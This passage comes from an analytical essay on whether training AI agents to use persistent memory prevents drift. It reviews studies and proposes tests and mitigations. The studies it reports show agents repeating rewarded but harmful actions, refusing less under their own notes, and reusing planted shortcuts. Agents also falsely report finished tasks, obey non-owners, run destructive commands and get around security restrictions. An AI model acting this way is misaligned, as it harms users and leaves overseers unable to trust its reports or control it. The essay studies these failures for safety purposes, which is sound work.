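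Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they had received. In one, a medical agent whose record favoured reassurance and breathing exercises recommended them to a person who had been shot. Across the cases, seven leading models of the time often repeated what had earned good feedback in ways that harmed the user or the business. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this most often and GPT-5 least, and none of the models did it without the memories. The same kind of reminder reduced the average rate of such responses from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

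The researchers wrote those records themselves, but in another experiment they let the memory build up over 100 simulated customer conversations, testing the agent on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. According to their logs, the agent had just granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. This is close to Herd's argument that a stored belief can change what a goal requires, because the agent still aimed to serve customers well but had a new idea of what that meant. This was one simulation with a small test, so it shows that a single event can change an agent's behaviour but not how often that happens.

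### Obedience or a failure to generalize

An agent that follows instructions in a note may be doing what it was trained to do. A change in behavior caused by memories is a failure to generalize only if the agent learned to act well in ordinary contexts but doesn't when the memories are present. The four studies differ in whether they show such a failure, and in two other ways that affect how much evidence they provide about memory training.

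| Study | Had the models trained on memory use? | Source of the memories | Best description of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabas and colleagues | Mostly unknown; OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to support compaction | Another model wrote them to cause drift | A preference applied outside its scope |
| Yin and Du | Unlikely for GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 | The agents' own experience, before a change that the researchers made | Trust in experience that used to be right |
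| Roth and colleagues | Unknown; GPT-5-Codex came before OpenAI's first model trained on compaction | The agents' own games, with a planted shortcut | Reuse of a discovery by agents already willing to cheat |
| Shao and colleagues, refusals | Unknown | The agent's own notes on fixing bugs | Probably a failure to generalize |
| Shao and colleagues, 40 cases | Unknown | The researchers wrote them | Imitation of actions with good feedback |

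The drop in refusals is the best candidate for a failure to generalize. Without the memories, the model refused almost everything, so it already had the behaviour, and the memories' advice on fixing bugs gave it no reason to write harmful code. In the 40 cases, by contrast, the records practically recommended the wrong action.

The two explanations overlap, though. Telling models to treat memories as information reduced the effect in both MemDrift and the refusal test, which suggests the models had partly been treating the memories as instructions. A model that obeys a remark about paint has followed its context, but it has also failed to recognize that not everything in the context is a command, a rule it needs elsewhere too.

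These results show that an agent can behave unsafely even when its memory looks familiar. The memories were in plain English, and some came from the agent itself. But none of the studies compared a model before and after memory training, so they don't show whether such training makes the problem better or worse.

### A before-and-after test

The comparison needs three versions of one model: the starting model, a copy trained to use memory, and a copy trained for just as long on the same tasks without memory. The third is needed because reinforcement learning on any task may change how a model behaves. All three would receive the same notes in the same ordinary files.

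*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of a single memory. The researchers save an agent's state just before an action and continue from it twice, once with the original memories and once with one memory rewritten to remove the suspect part and keep the rest. The tools, environment and random seed stay the same. Checking ten memories at one step takes ten extra runs, which is too slow for a live product but fine for a study. The researchers developed the method to catch memories planted by attackers, but it would work equally well on an agent's own mistakes.

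Let H(π, m) be how often model π behaves badly with notes m. The effect of the suspect notes is

E(π) = H(π, suspect) − H(π, neutral)

and the effect of training is E after training minus E before. The researchers would also have to measure how much accurate notes help, because an agent could bring E down to zero by ignoring its memory altogether. The table gives invented results.

| Model | Bad conduct, neutral notes | Bad conduct, suspect notes | Gain in success from accurate notes |
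|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 40% | 15 points |
| After: more skill, same judgement | 8% | 40% | 30 points |
| After: more skill, better judgement | 8% | 20% | 30 points |
| After: more skill, too much trust | 8% | 55% | 30 points |
| After: memory ignored | 8% | 10% | 2 points |

A developer that looked only at success with accurate notes couldn't tell the three middle outcomes apart.

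The suspect notes should include personal preferences, outdated rules, records of shortcuts, and ordinary work notes followed by a harmful request. The trainer would leave at least one kind out of training, since a model that improved on the kinds it was trained on might only have learned to recognize them. For shortcuts, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) also plants hacks that can be detected automatically, but in command-line tasks, which are closer to a coding agent's work than Wordle is.

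To distinguish obedience from poor judgement, the researchers could move a preference from memory into the current request. An agent should run quick validation if the user asks for it today, but shouldn't infer that he wants it from how he reads novels. If training made the agent less likely to run quick validation in both cases, it would have learned to resist preferences in general.

The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose training lowers the rate of bad conduct from 40 to 30 percent with suspect notes but leaves it at 8 percent with neutral notes. The test would need about 470 independent tasks for each combination of model and notes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level. Paired runs from the same saved state should reduce that number.

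All of this concerns how a model reads notes. To test whether training also changes what it writes, researchers could have each version do the same work and keep its own notes, then give each set of notes to the same fixed model. The bug-fixing strategies from Shao and colleagues would be a good starting point, because the agent wrote them during normal work and the harmful requests for testing them already exist.

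## Can training reproduce months of self-written notes?

An agent writes each note after reading earlier ones, so a tendency too slight to notice in one session can grow over many. In an invented example, the payment team's agent starts with a 1 percent chance of ignoring a failing test without looking into it, and each session's notes multiply that chance by 1.02. The chance is 1.3 percent after 12 sessions and 52 percent after 200. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 1 to 1.3 percent, a developer would need about 24,000 runs at each of those two points. If each session multiplied the chance by 0.98 instead, the habit would fade. Long memory histories are therefore a separate problem, because the multiplier has little effect in a short episode and every note in the directory may look ordinary.

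### How errors compound

The idea comes from imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert, such as a driver. The policy learns from situations the expert encountered. After a small steering error, it reaches situations the expert never demonstrated, where it is likely to make another.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out two bounds on the damage. Let T be the number of steps, ε the probability that the policy and the expert choose different actions, and J the total cost, with each step costing between 0 and 1. If ε is the error rate in situations the expert reaches, then

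J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

If ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With ε = 0.001, T = 30 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.9 in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

These are worst cases. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square in the first bound by imagining a learner that never recovers from its first mistake, and adds up the steps it loses. With the same error rate, this learner loses about 0.46 steps out of 30, but 18.8 out of 200. If it lost only one step per mistake, the losses would be 0.03 and 0.2.

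For memory, the advantage of learning from one's own situations therefore depends largely on whether a mistake can be repaired. If it can't, u may be as large as T, and the advantage is lost. A wrong note can be repaired as long as something makes the agent doubt it and the evidence behind it still exists. When the payment team's agent dropped the "until" from its note about refund tests, a later session could not recover the missing word from the note alone.

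Compounding isn't inevitable either. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that the number of demonstrations a learner needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. This result requires training with the logarithmic loss, total payoffs on a fixed scale, and a limit on the complexity of the possible policies.

Reinforcement learning on memory resembles the second case, since the agent trains on notes that it wrote itself. But the resemblance lasts only until the episode ends, and episodes in the published systems include a few dozen memory updates at most. Commercial training may run longer. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told 80,000 Hours that he expected reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most", rather than over a year. The number of updates matters more than the elapsed time, because an agent that works around the clock could update its notes more often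 in a week than the payment team's agent does in three months.

### What repeated rewriting does to good notes

The most direct evidence of compounding in memory comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. Without memory, GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 of their chosen ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver has to work out the rule behind changes to a coloured grid. They then gave it the correct solutions and had it write general lessons from them, updating the lessons after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved all 19 after 50 rounds of refreshing. The solutions it learned from were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the history of updates.

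A fall from 100 percent probably overstates the typical loss, because the researchers picked puzzles the model had already solved. They also ran a larger test ten times on 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of updates and 38.5 percent after ten. A loss of 20 points is still large, given that the agent had the correct answers while it took notes.

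The harm from rewriting appeared late. In a simulated science laboratory, scores peaked near the 20th update and declined through the 100th. In WebShop, an agent succeeded 64 percent of the time with lessons from 8 past runs but 20 percent of the time with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. A training episode with two dozen updates would end near a peak like the one in the laboratory, so training would reward rewriting that does harm later.

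Zhang and colleagues also gave four recent models full control over their memory, including revising and deleting entries. The table gives their accuracy on ARC-AGI puzzles, in percent.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its no-memory level, although the researchers write that every model fell to that level or below. Some decline from a model's best score would appear by chance, since the best score is the highest of several measurements. Even so, two of the four models finished at least ten points below their no-memory levels.

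The lessons got worse, partly because rewriting them removed the conditions under which they applied, as happened to the note about refund tests. Context length doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points.

### Memory over a long stream of tasks

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, followed eight memory setups through streams of 132 to 1,170 tasks with two models, Qwen3-8B and MiniMax-M2.7. Besides the usual score on the stream, they tested saved versions of the memory on tasks that the agent had never seen, and on tasks from earlier in the stream. They call the second measure backward transfer:

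BWT(t) = average of [score on a task with the memory from t updates later − score with the memory at the time]

Scores on the stream poorly predicted scores on new tasks. On APIBench, which tests whether a model can pick the right programming tool, Qwen3-8B scored 64.5 percent on the stream without memory and 80.8 percent with G-Memory, which organizes experience in a graph. On new tasks of the same kind, it scored 67.5 percent with the finished memory and 67.8 percent without memory. In several other cases, a memory saved partway through the stream led to higher scores on new tasks than the final one.

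Backward transfer was often positive over short gaps but fluctuated or shrank over longer ones. Even at t = 1, just after the agent recorded a task and its feedback, the score on that task often rose by less than 5 points. So the updates added little that the agent could reuse, and later updates didn't reliably build on them.

Dong and colleagues also report that forgetting grows with the number of updates, but their measure would rise somewhat even if nothing were forgotten. It subtracts the latest score on a task from the best score so far, and the best score tends to rise with more attempts. For example, a model with a 50% chance of solving a task, whatever its notes contain, would appear to forget 25 points on average after two measurements and 47 after five. Backward transfer doesn't have this flaw, so it is better evidence that early gains don't last.

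Neither study trained a model to manage long-lived memory. Both tested models with fixed weights as they kept updating their notes, so they don't show whether training on longer chains would prevent the decline.

### Can a developer build a realistic memory?

A developer could avoid long training episodes by starting from an artificial directory that looks three months old. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Alex Mallen explains what this approach might miss. He is writing about testing before release, but the argument also applies to training.

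Mallen imagines an AI that behaves well in most situations but occasionally writes a note encouraging later sessions to adopt a value its developer doesn't share. He argues that a value concerned with the long-term future is especially likely to spread this way because it gives the AI a reason to influence its successors. A disposition too rare for tests to find could therefore become common after release. Developers may be able to build a synthetic memory bank (an artificial collection of notes) as large as a real one, but they may be unable to simulate "a sufficiently long causal chain leading up to it", including the selection of which memories survive.

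Choosing which notes to keep can change a memory a lot, even when no note is harmful and the agent has no hidden aims. Suppose a directory starts with 1,000 notes, ten of them labelled "always apply", and at each cleanup the agent keeps 95 percent of ordinary notes and 99 percent of labelled ones. The labelled notes' share of the directory grows from 1 percent to 7 percent after 50 cleanups and 38 percent after 100. A developer who copied the proportions in which agents write notes would get the right kinds of note but far too few labelled ones.

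A developer could close that gap by measuring the survival rates and adjusting the synthetic notes to match. Closing it is harder when a note's survival depends on what the agent did with it, because the note can change the work that later determines whether the agent keeps it. The developer would then have to run the agent on the work as well.

Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" and said there were no clear examples of it. A commenter on his post expected selection among text memories to be less intense and more benign than reinforcement learning. The commenter reasoned that text can't easily turn a model into a schemer while its weights stay fixed, and that memories selected for their effects over six months go through few rounds of selection. The commenter therefore thought bad habits already visible in training, such as careless work or reward hacking, were more likely to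 spread than a desire for power. A reply pointed out that work in deployment, unlike work in a training episode, has lasting effects that later sessions can build on, so a deployed agent has more reason to think about the long term.

Careless habits would be enough to cause trouble for the payment team. The closest experimental case is Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent, which got worse only after round 60, so a test that stopped at round 50 would have missed the change.

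### Two weeks with persistent agents

Researchers can also look for drift in real deployments. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran agents continuously for two weeks in February 2026. The agents had email accounts and could edit their own memory and standing instructions. Twenty researchers interacted with them, often trying to make them fail.

The researchers identified at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices on to one another. One agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret that someone other than its owner had told it. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when they hadn't.

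False reports like these would be a serious problem in a memory file, since a later session would have little reason to redo work recorded as finished. But the study doesn't show that agents got worse as their notes accumulated. The researchers looked for weaknesses and didn't estimate how often they occur, and their setup didn't follow the software's security recommendations. People also started most of the agents' actions. Serious failures occurred within two weeks of persistent operation, but a fresh agent with the same access might have failed in many of the same ways.

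### Making training longer and more varied

Some evidence suggests that training on longer work helps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model after it got around security restrictions, and attributes these failures mainly to its persistence. But OpenAI also found that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. The post gives no figures and describes long runs rather than notes passed between sessions. It still supports the general point that a developer can find a failure caused by length and reduce it through training.

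The obvious next step is to train on tasks with many sessions, where the agent has to work from notes it wrote earlier. The main difficulty is time, because each session must wait for the previous one. If a session takes 30 minutes, an episode with 200 sessions takes 100 hours, and running many episodes in parallel doesn't shorten that. CompactionRL's 180 training steps would then take just over two years. It would also be even harder to tell from the final reward which of hundreds of notes had helped.

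A trainer can save time by starting from stored memories, as Memory-R2 does for single sessions. DAgger, a method proposed by Ross and colleagues, suggests how to extend this. It runs the current policy, asks an expert for the right action in each situation the policy reaches, adds the answers to all the earlier data, and trains again. For memory, the trainer could save the directories each version of the model produces, have the next version extend them by a few sessions, and repeat. The saved chains of sessions would keep growing without any single episode having to run for months.

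This approach has drawbacks. DAgger's guarantee requires more rounds as the task gets longer, and its bound on the error includes an added constant. Someone also has to know what the agent should do with each directory. An engineer could probably say for a failing refund test, but an engineer's time is expensive. The earlier parts of each chain would also come from older versions of the model, so they might differ from what the current version would write.

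Randomized memories are much easier to produce than months of self-written notes. A program can generate thousands of directories with outdated notes, contradictions and missing conditions, and the trainer knows the right response because the program planted the problem. Liu and colleagues' results with irrelevant text suggest that variety limits the loss of skill in new environments, but they don't show that variety teaches judgement. Random changes won't reproduce the way notes are selected unless the trainer models that selection.

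Replaying memories from consenting customers would supply that selection. The trainer would need both the notes and the state of the project at the time. Removing private information could also remove the detail that made a note misleading. Customers who consent may differ from those who refuse. An earlier model would have written the notes, so the new model would again learn from situations that another policy reached, as in the first bound.

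OpenAI's experience offers limited support for replay. The company built tests from incidents in internal use and found that improving on those tests made the model safer in deployment. It also replayed a small set of internal environments to check its new monitoring system, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI used these replays for testing rather than training, and notes that it couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly.

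### Keeping deployed memory shorter and simpler

A developer can limit what an agent retains instead of extending training to match deployment. Zhang and colleagues tested several restrictions on memory updates with GPT-5.4 and measured accuracy after 400 steps.

| What the agent could do with its lessons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite entries | 43.2% |
| Add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
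| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the raw records | 76.6% |

Hiding old entries while the agent wrote new ones raised accuracy by 20 points, which is good evidence that earlier notes distort later ones. Letting the agent delete entries raised it by 14 points. Keeping complete records worked best, but these accumulate quickly and cost money to read. In Dong and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, even simple methods that retrieved past examples used more than four times as many tokens as a model without memory, and the most expensive method used 36 times as many.

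Human review can also help. When Zhang and colleagues removed one faulty workflow that led the agent in WebShop to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying, the success rate rose. But at two minutes per line, the payment team would need almost five hours to check its 140-line index, and the shortened refund note might still look reasonable.

Automatic deletion is cheaper but can remove the wrong notes. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose checking new entries for consistency before storing them, controlling access, and letting notes lose relevance over time. Their framework is conceptual, and the checks would slow the agent down. For the relevance of a note they use

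w = exp(−(Δ/η)^κ)

where Δ is the time since the agent last retrieved the note, η sets how quickly relevance fades, and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a note that the agent hasn't used for 60 days has a relevance of 0.14, while one it uses every week never falls below 0.79. An agent that consults the refund note at every test failure would therefore keep it fresh, while a correction that it never opens would fade away.

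Separate stores can keep a mistake in one project from affecting another. When Zhang and colleagues had an agent combine lessons from 15 science tasks in one memory, overgeneralized entries built up about five times as fast as when it wrote lessons for each task separately. Dong and colleagues found that memory from mathematics problems lowered scores on physics questions. But a useful lesson in one store doesn't help elsewhere, and an individual store can still go wrong over time, as the payment team's did.

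Mallen suggests running some sessions without memory, and using a copy of the model without the memory to monitor the copy that has it. A bad note would not influence the monitor, but the monitor may miss a bad action because it lacks the context to recognize one. He also recommends repeating safety tests during deployment, which takes staff and computing power away from testing the next model.

Periodic resets would cap the number of updates in a chain. A developer that had trained a model on chains of 24 updates could clear the memory after every 24. But each reset would delete a lot of useful work, since inherited notes can help as much as they did in Sehgal and Panahandeh's bug searches.

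A less wasteful reset would keep the raw records and rebuild the notes from them in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues' first experiment supports this because lessons written from the whole set at once did no harm. For the payment team, a rebuild could recover the engineer's original instruction, including the "until". But three months of records might be too long to read at once, and the agent produced many of them while following its mistaken note. They would include several weeks in which it ignored refund failures and nobody complained.
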